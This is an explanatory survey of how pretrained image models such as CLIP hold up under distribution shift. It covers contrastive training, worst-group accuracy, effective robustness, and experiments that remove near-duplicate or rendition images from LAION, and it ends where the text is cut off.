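# Robustness of pretrained image models under distribution shift: foundation models as evaluators, worst-group accuracy and contrastive adapters

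## Pretrained image models and the two ways a shift can hurt them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a list, such as "cat" or "dog". For years researchers built classifiers by training a network on hand-labelled photographs, most often from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. These classifiers became very accurate on new images from the same collection, but their accuracy dropped, often steeply, on drawings or on photographs from another source. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that a classifier keeps under such a change.

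Much of the recent work on robustness concerns foundation models, which are large models that a laboratory trains once on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. A foundation model can be the model under test, but it can also be used to evaluate or repair other models' robustness or its own. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one to check whether a test image still fits its label, while *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) keeps one frozen and builds a repair on top of it. A weakness in the pretrained model carries over into each of these uses, so evaluation and repair are best considered together.

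### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) recurs throughout this literature. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built it at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from public internet sources. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

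Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order. A photograph has many acceptable captions, so most of the effort of predicting exact wording is wasted. The team then trained the model to pick which whole text goes with which image instead, and this made learning another four times as efficient.

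CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In the best versions, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence through layers that mix information between patches (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The text encoder is a transformer that takes a short text. Each encoder ends in a linear projection to a vector of the same size, which CLIP scales to length 1 to produce the embedding. Because embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

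Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N texts, which gives N × N similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768 there are more than a billion wrong pairings in every batch. Writing s(i, j) for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,i)/τ) ) ]

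The first term is small when image i is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when text i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The loss is called "contrastive" because it pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP learns τ during training, starting from 0.07, with a minimum of 0.01.

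This loss requires each picture to lie near its own caption, but it doesn't use classes, so two pictures of the same species need not lie close together. An embedding will therefore tend to carry whatever helps to tell one caption from 32,767 others, which may well include the beach behind the bird.

Recent models still use this training recipe. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains Google DeepMind's image-text encoders with a CLIP-style loss and two other losses that need no text. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, keeps the contrastive loss but changes almost everything else in the training setup, including image resolution and batch size.

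### Zero-shot classification

Matching images to texts is already most of what a classifier needs. A user writes each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a class embedding. The image then gets the label whose class embedding is nearest to its own. This is zero-shot classification, since it involves no training on the task. As a probability for class c given image x, the rule is

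P(c | x) = exp( cos(v(x), t(c)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(v(x), t(k)) / τ )

where v(x) is the image embedding, t(c) is the class embedding, and the sum runs over all classes. Five years on, *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) gives the rule in the same form.

In an invented example with two classes, a photograph of a cat has similarity 0.27 to the cat prompt and 0.24 to the dog prompt. Dividing by a temperature τ of 0.01 gives 27 and 24. Only the difference of 3 matters, so the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. With τ at 0.07 the probability would be about 0.61, because the temperature changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

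If the photograph is replaced with a pencil drawing of the same cat, the similarities might be 0.22 for "cat" and 0.23 for "dog". The model's answer then changes to "dog", with probability 0.73. The class embeddings are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from a slight move in the image embedding.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, because the text encoder receives no other information about the class. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, not an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "a photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.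 It did poorly on some specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, counting objects and detecting tumours.

Those scores are now old. *Perception Encoder* reports 85.4% on ImageNet for its largest model, again without training on the task. Even one of the small models in *SigLIP 2* (2025), a successor from Google, reaches 78.2%.

### What counts as a shift

Let p(x, y) be the distribution of images x and labels y in training, and q(x, y) the distribution at test time. Each splits into two factors: how common an image is, and which label is correct for it. A distribution shift, in the sense that matters for robustness, changes the first and leaves the second alone:

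q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x)

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them.

The second condition is necessary. As the same textbook points out, if the correct labels could change freely, every cat might become a "dog" overnight while the images stayed the same, and no method could detect this from the images.

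A change in what the labels mean is usually called concept shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts "remission" or "complications" for flu patients. Later, the doctors begin to count other outcomes as complications, although the patients are the same as before. Making the model more robust does not help here, and the only remedy is new labels.

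Real benchmarks can mix the two. One video dataset used to test ImageNet models has the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so evaluators pool a model's predictions for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". If a model misses a woman in a raincoat, at least part of the problem is that ImageNet has no class for her. CLIP can avoid this problem by taking each dataset's own class names as prompts. Radford and colleagues found that this improved its robustness score by 5 points on average, with most of the gain on a few datasets.

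Shifts are also harder to identify for CLIP, because p is the distribution of 400 million web images. A set of sketches is certainly a shift for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP's training images may already include similar sketches, so a shift has to be shown rather than assumed.

### One task, two kinds of shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice, includes a satellite-image task that contains both shifts that matter here. The classifier must name the land use shown in an image, for example "school" or "mall". The dataset has 523,846 images, each with a year and a world region.

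Koh and colleagues train on images from before a certain year and test on later ones. This is a dataset-level shift, in which the test images come from a source, here a time period, that is absent from the training data. The usual measure is average accuracy on the new data.

The regions behave differently. Images from the Americas and from Africa occur in both training and test data, though in unequal numbers. In the example that Koh and colleagues give, accuracy is 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. This is group shift, and it needs no new dataset, because the badly served images were in the test set all along. (In most of the work on group robustness a group is narrower than a region. It is a subset of one class whose members share an attribute, so African schools would be one group and African malls another.)

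Both kinds of shift can be described by modeling the data as a mixture of domains, Σ w(d) P(d), where P(d) is the distribution of images and labels within domain d and w(d) is that domain's share. In a dataset-level shift, the test data come from domains that were absent from training, while in a group shift every test domain was present in training and only the shares change. Accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of the accuracies on its groups. Worst-group accuracy is worth reporting because it is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any mix of the same groups.

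A model's average accuracy can be high even when its accuracy on one group is low. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 950 from common groups and 50 from a rare one. A model that gets 940 of the 950 and 10 of the 50 right has an average accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy on the rare group is 20%.

- Common groups: 940/950, about 99%
- Rare group: 10/50, or 20%
- All images: 950/1,000, or 95%

If the model is then used where the rare group makes up half of the images, its accuracy falls to about 59%, even though none of the images are of a new kind. The average limits how large such a group can be, but small groups are the ones people overlook. With an average of 95%, a group with 20% accuracy can make up at most 6.25% of the test set, even if the model makes no mistakes on the other images.

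Good results on one kind of shift are weak evidence of good results on another. Koh and colleagues cite work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Zhang and Ré begin by noting that earlier studies had found foundation models impressively robust to dataset-level shifts, but few had measured accuracy for each group.

Ordinary training has the same weakness as the average. Its name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and it chooses the model f that minimizes the mean loss over the N training examples:

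(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. If the 1,000 images above were training data, the rare group would supply only 5% of the terms in this sum. A shortcut that works for the other 95% can then be a bargain. Such a shortcut is a spurious correlation, a link between an attribute and the label that holds in some data without defining the class, like the one between water backgrounds and waterbirds in the Waterbirds benchmark.

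Zero-shot CLIP never trains on the lopsided dataset, which protects it only partly from this problem. Radford and colleagues warn that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation found in both its pretraining data and the test data, and web photographs of ducks presumably often show water.

### What a user can train at each level of access

What anyone can do about a weak group depends on how much of the model its owner makes available.

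At the narrowest level of access, a user can only send inputs and read labels or scores. The obvious adjustment is to reword the prompt and check the result on labelled examples. A user who receives scores can also train a prompt, such as a pattern of pixels laid over every image. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this without gradients, the slopes that normally guide training. The user nudges all the prompt's parameters at once in a random direction, queries the model, then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference between the two losses gives a rough estimate of the slope. Each step is noisy and takes at least two queries, so the number of queries can grow quickly.

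The next level provides embeddings, which commercial services offer today. For example, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced public access to a Google model that maps text, images, video and audio into one space. A user can embed the training images once, store the vectors, and train a small model on them without running the large network again during training. Two such small models matter most here.

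A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns its decision boundaries from labelled examples, using frozen embeddings. It multiplies an embedding u of size D by a weight matrix with one column per class, with the weights fitted by ERM. The zero-shot rule is also a linear classifier, but its weights are the class embeddings from the text encoder.

An adapter changes the embedding instead. In the version that Zhang and Ré use, it is a network with two layers,

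f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ( W₁ᵀ u )

where W₁ compresses the embedding from D numbers to a smaller number H, σ sets negative values to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to D. The output, scaled to length 1, takes the place of the image embedding in the zero-shot rule, while the class embeddings stay put. With D = 1,024 and H = 128, for example, an adapter has 262,144 weights, against 2,048 for a linear probe on two classes. That is still tiny beside the model underneath. Unlike the probe, the adapter can bend the space, so it can bring together images that no single flat boundary would put on the same side.

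Access to a model's embeddings alone can be enough to improve accuracy substantially. In *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained about 50,000 parameters on a model's outputs, one dataset after another, and reached an average accuracy of 85.4% over ten datasets, compared with 61.0% for zero-shot classification. However, these averages cover all images and don't show how accuracy changed for any particular group.

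Access to the full weights allows all the remaining methods. A user can keep the original weights frozen and still pass gradients through the network, which makes it possible to train prompts efficiently or insert adapters between layers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Xiao and colleagues note that the memory it needs for weights, intermediate results, gradients and optimizer state grows with the size of the model, and that training can erode the knowledge that made the model worth reusing.

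Fine-tuning also makes a pretrained model harder to evaluate. Radford and colleagues used linear probes in their own evaluation, although they acknowledge that fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy. Fine-tuning adapts the embeddings to each dataset, which can mask what pretraining failed to learn, while a linear classifier is too inflexible to mask much.

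## Effective robustness: accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

A classifier that does well on sketches may be robust, or it may just be accurate on most images. To tell which, we need to know its accuracy on the standard test, its accuracy under shift, and roughly what accuracy under shift to expect from a model with that standard accuracy.

Five datasets supply most of the shifted tests for ImageNet. Researchers call these shifts natural because nobody altered existing images to produce them. The table gives accuracies (in %) from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) for two models whose image network is a ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. One was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other is zero-shot CLIP.

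| Test set | Contents | ImageNet-trained | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the standard test | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure | 64.3 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| ObjectNet | objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, with 113 ImageNet classes | 32.6 | 44.2 |
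| ImageNet-A | web photographs of 200 classes, kept only if a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 2.7 | 29.4 |

CLIP scores 14 points lower than the other model on ImageNet, the standard test, but higher on four of the five other tests. It still scores lower on ImageNetV2, although its accuracy drops by only 6 points from ImageNet, compared with 12 for the other model. Whether that smaller drop counts as greater robustness depends on what a model with 62% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score on ImageNetV2.

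### Accuracy on a line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary models. Under shift, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. Ranking them by shifted accuracy would put the second model first, even though it lost 14 points against 5, only because it started with much higher accuracy on ImageNet.

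One study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out how well standard accuracy predicts accuracy under distribution shift. In plots of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, the 78 models trained on ImageNet without any robustness technique fell close to a straight line. The line explained nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

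The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale would sooner or later predict something impossible. Taori and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy a to its logit:

logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) )

On this scale the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about 18 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. If w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, the baseline prediction for a model with standard accuracy a is

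β(a) = expit( w · logit(a) + b )

where expit is the inverse of the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond this prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under shift.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.8. A model with 76% standard accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.35, which converts back to 58.7%. If the model reaches 70% under shift, its effective robustness is about 11 points. For an ordinary model with 90% standard accuracy, the line predicts 80.2% under shift. That is a drop of about 10 points, compared with a predicted drop of 17 points at 76%. The drop shrinks as standard accuracy rises, even with no gain in effective robustness.

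A model can also have high effective robustness and be useless. Suppose someone applies a robustness technique to an ordinary model with 76% and 58.7%, and the result scores 60% on the standard test and 50% under shift. The line predicts 40.3% for a model at 60%, so effective robustness is almost 10 points, yet the technique has made the model worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the plain change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings:

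acc₂(with the technique) − acc₂(without it)

In the example this is −8.7 points. Real models trained to withstand adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) showed a similar pattern. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, they averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness. Taori and colleagues ask for both numbers to be positive, and few models in their collection met this standard.

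Most of the techniques tested did not improve robustness to natural shifts. Some models trained on far more data were more accurate under these shifts than their standard test accuracy predicted, though not by much. The best of them reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

### Why there should be a line at all

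In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, including older types such as nearest neighbours and random forests. On the satellite images described earlier, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved models along the line but rarely off it.

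Nothing in the older theory predicts this. The usual bounds limit how far the two accuracies can lie apart, and within those limits a model could land anywhere. Miller and colleagues offer a toy model in which a line does appear. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each example is a point μy plus random noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and also moves the class centres by β in a random direction Δ (this β is just a number, unrelated to the baseline above). Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

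Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

The probit, Φ⁻¹, is a change of scale much like the logit. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Without that term, every linear classifier falls on the same line of slope α/γ, regardless of how it was trained.

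The argument holds only if θ is independent of Δ, which is true if the training data contain no information about the shift. Other pretraining data may contain such information, in which case θ·Δ can be reliably positive and the model can be above the line. Web-trained models are therefore natural candidates for effective robustness, and its likely source is information about the shift in their training data.

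### CLIP's gain in 2021

Radford and colleagues found such a jump when they averaged accuracy over seven natural shifts, the five in the table plus two sets of video frames. Every zero-shot CLIP model lay far above the line for ImageNet models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller. Earlier robustness techniques had produced no comparable improvement on these tests.

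Training CLIP on ImageNet's labels reduced this gain, however. When the team trained a linear probe on those labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet. With a few labelled images per class, CLIP kept part of its robustness advantage, but less of it as the number of images grew.

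Training on ImageNet may cause the lack of robustness by teaching models shortcuts that work only on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues did not conclude this, because CLIP differed from earlier models in too many ways to isolate the cause. It was trained on a different mix of 400 million images, with captions instead of labels and a contrastive loss, and it used prompts at test time.

### Tracing the gain to the data

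Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined those five candidates in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test the captions, they needed one set of images with both labels and natural text. Many ImageNet pictures come from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For example, one picture of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night".

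They then trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's own text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The caption-trained models were weak, reaching at most 31.5% on ImageNet from natural captions alone, so this comparison covers only the lower part of the line. Still, if captions alone brought robustness, some should have appeared there.

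The converse experiment started from data on which CLIP does become robust, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images called YFCC-15M. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. They used no language model, though the labels came from a simple text search of the captions. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full set. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's.

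Prompts did not explain the model's effective robustness. Over a hundred variations, some with random words around the class name, changed accuracy a good deal, but the few that increased effective robustness did so only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing is equally bad on every test and so always narrows the accuracy gap between tests. This is another reason to look at relative robustness too. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gained little or no effective robustness.

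This leaves size and the mix of images. Fang and colleagues did not test size themselves but relied on earlier experiments, in which training on smaller random samples of a dataset lowered accuracy but kept models on the same line. Taori and colleagues had trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and seen no change in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, though they cautioned that size might matter only for datasets larger than ImageNet. The evidence for ruling out size is therefore weaker than the evidence for ruling out captions.

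Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) partly filled this gap in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on data from six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not necessarily beat barely filtered ones.

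Training on a mix of sources did not combine the strengths of each. A mix of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection of web images with their alt texts, produced a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs did not raise it. Within this range, then, adding data from a worse source dilutes the robustness gained from the better one, even when the total doubles. Most of these models were trained on 15 million pairs or fewer, and OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million, so the result does not show what happens with much larger datasets.

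### Which test counts as standard

All of these comparisons measure standard accuracy on ImageNet. This test is in-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, meaning that its images come from the same source as the training data, but it is not in-distribution for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that using ImageNet as the standard test can determine whether a model appears effectively robust.

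Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the ImageNet models, so they seemed more robust. Shi and colleagues then built a second standard test from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by matching captions to class names. At the same accuracy on this test, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the YFCC models. Each group looked robust when the standard test came from the other group's training distribution. A model scores lower on unfamiliar images, so the line predicts a low accuracy under shift, and the model exceeds that prediction.

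Their remedy is to use both standard tests at once. The baseline becomes a plane:

β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b )

where x is accuracy on the ImageNet test and y is accuracy on a test drawn from the other training source. Effective robustness is again actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy. To fit the plane they trained about a hundred models per comparison, many of them on mixtures of the two sources.

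On average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the advantage of the CLIP models nearly vanished:

| CLIP models trained on | Effective robustness, ImageNet test only | Effective robustness, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

The plane also predicts much better than a single line, accounting for 98% of the variation on ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison, against 22% for the line. The zero for LAION is an average of small deviations from the prediction, ranging from −1.10 on sketches to +1.77 on ObjectNet.

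The remaining effective robustness is small partly because the fit includes the CLIP models themselves, and because the second accuracy largely identifies which data a model was trained on. A better test uses models that were left out of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R alone, it fell from almost 40 points to 7.5.

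In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) accept that no model stands out when the standard test includes another source besides ImageNet. They still use ImageNet alone as the baseline, and write that, relative to it, most zero-shot CLIP models are "without doubt significantly more robust" than fine-tuned or supervised ones. They also report a simpler measure, average accuracy under shift divided by ImageNet accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP also came first on this measure for every type of network. Models trained only on ImageNet images, with labels or captions, typically kept less than half of their accuracy under shift.

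The quotient can rise with standard accuracy alone, which is the problem Taori and colleagues set out to remove. On the invented line above, the ordinary model with 76% standard accuracy keeps 77% of that accuracy under shift and the one with 90% keeps 89%, although neither has any effective robustness. Foundation Model-oriented Robustness is also a quotient of accuracies, so the same caution applies.

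The two papers disagree less than they seem to. CLIP's advantage is real for someone who has to choose a model and wants to know how it will do on sketches from its ImageNet score alone. The plane is the right tool for judging whether CLIP's way of training generalises better than expected from its data, and the answer is roughly no. This fits well with Fang and colleagues, who had already attributed the gain to the training images.

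However, using the plane requires a test set from each model's training source, and OpenAI never released one for CLIP. The finding of no gain is therefore based on public reproductions and cannot be checked directly on the 2021 models. The finding also assumes that sketches and renditions are further from the web data than ImageNet is, which may be false if the web data already contain many of them.

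### Where the line breaks

The linear trend has been observed on certain datasets, and there are clear exceptions, such as ImageNet-A. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, while for stronger models each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines with a bend between them, and Shi and colleagues left the dataset out.

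Accuracy follows the line less consistently under synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing images. Miller and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. The line accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy with simulated fog, but only 44% with plain random noise. Their toy model suggests that this is because images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while plain noise adds the same amount in all of them. The noise therefore does most damage to classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation, so two models with equal standard accuracy can perform very differently on noisy images. When the team gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the figure rose from 44% to 93%.

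Robustness to synthetic changes also poorly predicts robustness to natural shifts. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was less accurate than its ImageNet-trained counterparts on corrupted and restyled ImageNet images. Its effective robustness on these images was comparable to theirs, so it did about as well as its lower ImageNet accuracy would predict, without the large advantage it has on natural shifts.

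Accuracy can also depart from the line under natural shifts. In one task from the WILDS benchmark, a classifier detects tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

The relation can even reverse, so that models that do better on the standard test do worse under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, are enough to produce this. Intuitively, a model has to rely on accidental details to fit wrongly labelled pictures, which may do little harm until a shift changes those details.

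If shortcuts are as harmful as people fear, such reversals should be common, but benchmarks rarely show them. Two papers from 2025 attribute this to flaws in the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular test sets contain no shift of the harmful type. Shortcuts learned in training still help on these test sets, or at least do not reduce accuracy, so a close linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy is no evidence that models avoid them.

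In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search shifted test sets for coherent subsets of images on which the linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy fails, and they find such subsets in widely used benchmarks. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes a chest X-ray case in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, though their average accuracy there remained high. Effective robustness compares two averages, so it can miss this type of failure completely.

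The same weakness affects methods that estimate accuracy under shift without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they fail on test sets whose groups involve a strong spurious correlation. On single-class subsets, which have no such correlation, the estimates ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

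## Whether the test images are new to models trained on web data

A high score on sketches or blurred photographs shows generalization only if the model's training data contained few similar images. A CLIP model that recognizes a sketched violin may have generalized from photographs, or it may have learned from the many sketches on the web, which include some of violins.

The direct way to find out is to delete the suspect images from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Researchers run these experiments on CLIP models they train themselves, mostly on LAION. The loss depends heavily on which images they delete.

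### Deleting near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from a separate CLIP model. By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, but only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with closer matches in LAION. It classified 35% correctly when the closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the match was almost perfect.

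This correlation proves little by itself, since a plain drawing of a common object is probably both easy to recognise and frequent on the web. The team therefore changed the training data. They wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is, so for each test image t they deleted every LAION image x with

s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z)

where s is the similarity and z runs over ImageNet's training images. They started from the 200 million LAION images that remained after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's own training images so that both datasets had the same closest neighbour to each test image.

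Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the training set, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning against ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. These are small losses. The effective-robustness line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts only about 14% on the sketches at the same ImageNet accuracy, about 30 points below the pruned CLIP model.

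Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies were not the main source of CLIP's accuracy, and credited the scale and diversity of its training data instead. They did not claim to have measured accuracy on an unseen style, which would have required deleting every sketch from that data. They saw no clear way to define a sketch, which might or might not include a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in an ordinary photograph.

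### Deleting a whole style

A year later, much of the same group defined natural images and renditions by texture in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). An image counted as natural if it had fine, realistic texture, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in a painting or sketch. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, with a third label for ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the other 200 million. Because a few stray sketches could spoil the experiment, they kept only images that the classifiers sorted with 98% precision. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

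They then trained CLIP from scratch on three datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy (in %) on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets, after the team removed images of the wrong type from both groups.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
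| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, although it did slightly better on natural images than CLIP trained on the random sample. Adding back only clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy (middle row). This rules out the possibility that the loss came from removing the ambiguous images, which make up 64% of LAION under the strict sorting and are also missing from the natural-only dataset.

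The 2024 paper presents this as a direct challenge to the 2023 result, but the two measurements are compatible because removing near-copies of the test images is different from removing a whole style. When the 2024 team ran its classifiers on the 2023 training set, which had been pruned against all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. Roughly three quarters of the clear renditions remained. The 2023 model had lost the sketches that most resembled the test images but still had about twelve million other renditions to learn from.

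The interpretation of the 2023 result has to change. CLIP needs to have trained on drawings, though not on near-duplicates of the test sketches, to reach its high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Most of that accuracy is therefore not generalization to an unseen style.

The finding does not extend to ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs. On these, CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on all of LAION, so renditions do not explain that part of CLIP's advantage. Photographs from odd angles might explain it, but nobody tested this by removing them from the training data. The relative loss on renditions was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so it would probably also appear at 400 million.

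### Learning one style from others

Deleting every rendition from the training data tests whether a model can generalise from photographs to all kinds of drawing at once. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models can take smaller steps, such as recognising sketches after training on paintings and clip art, or recognising a sketched dog after training on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats.

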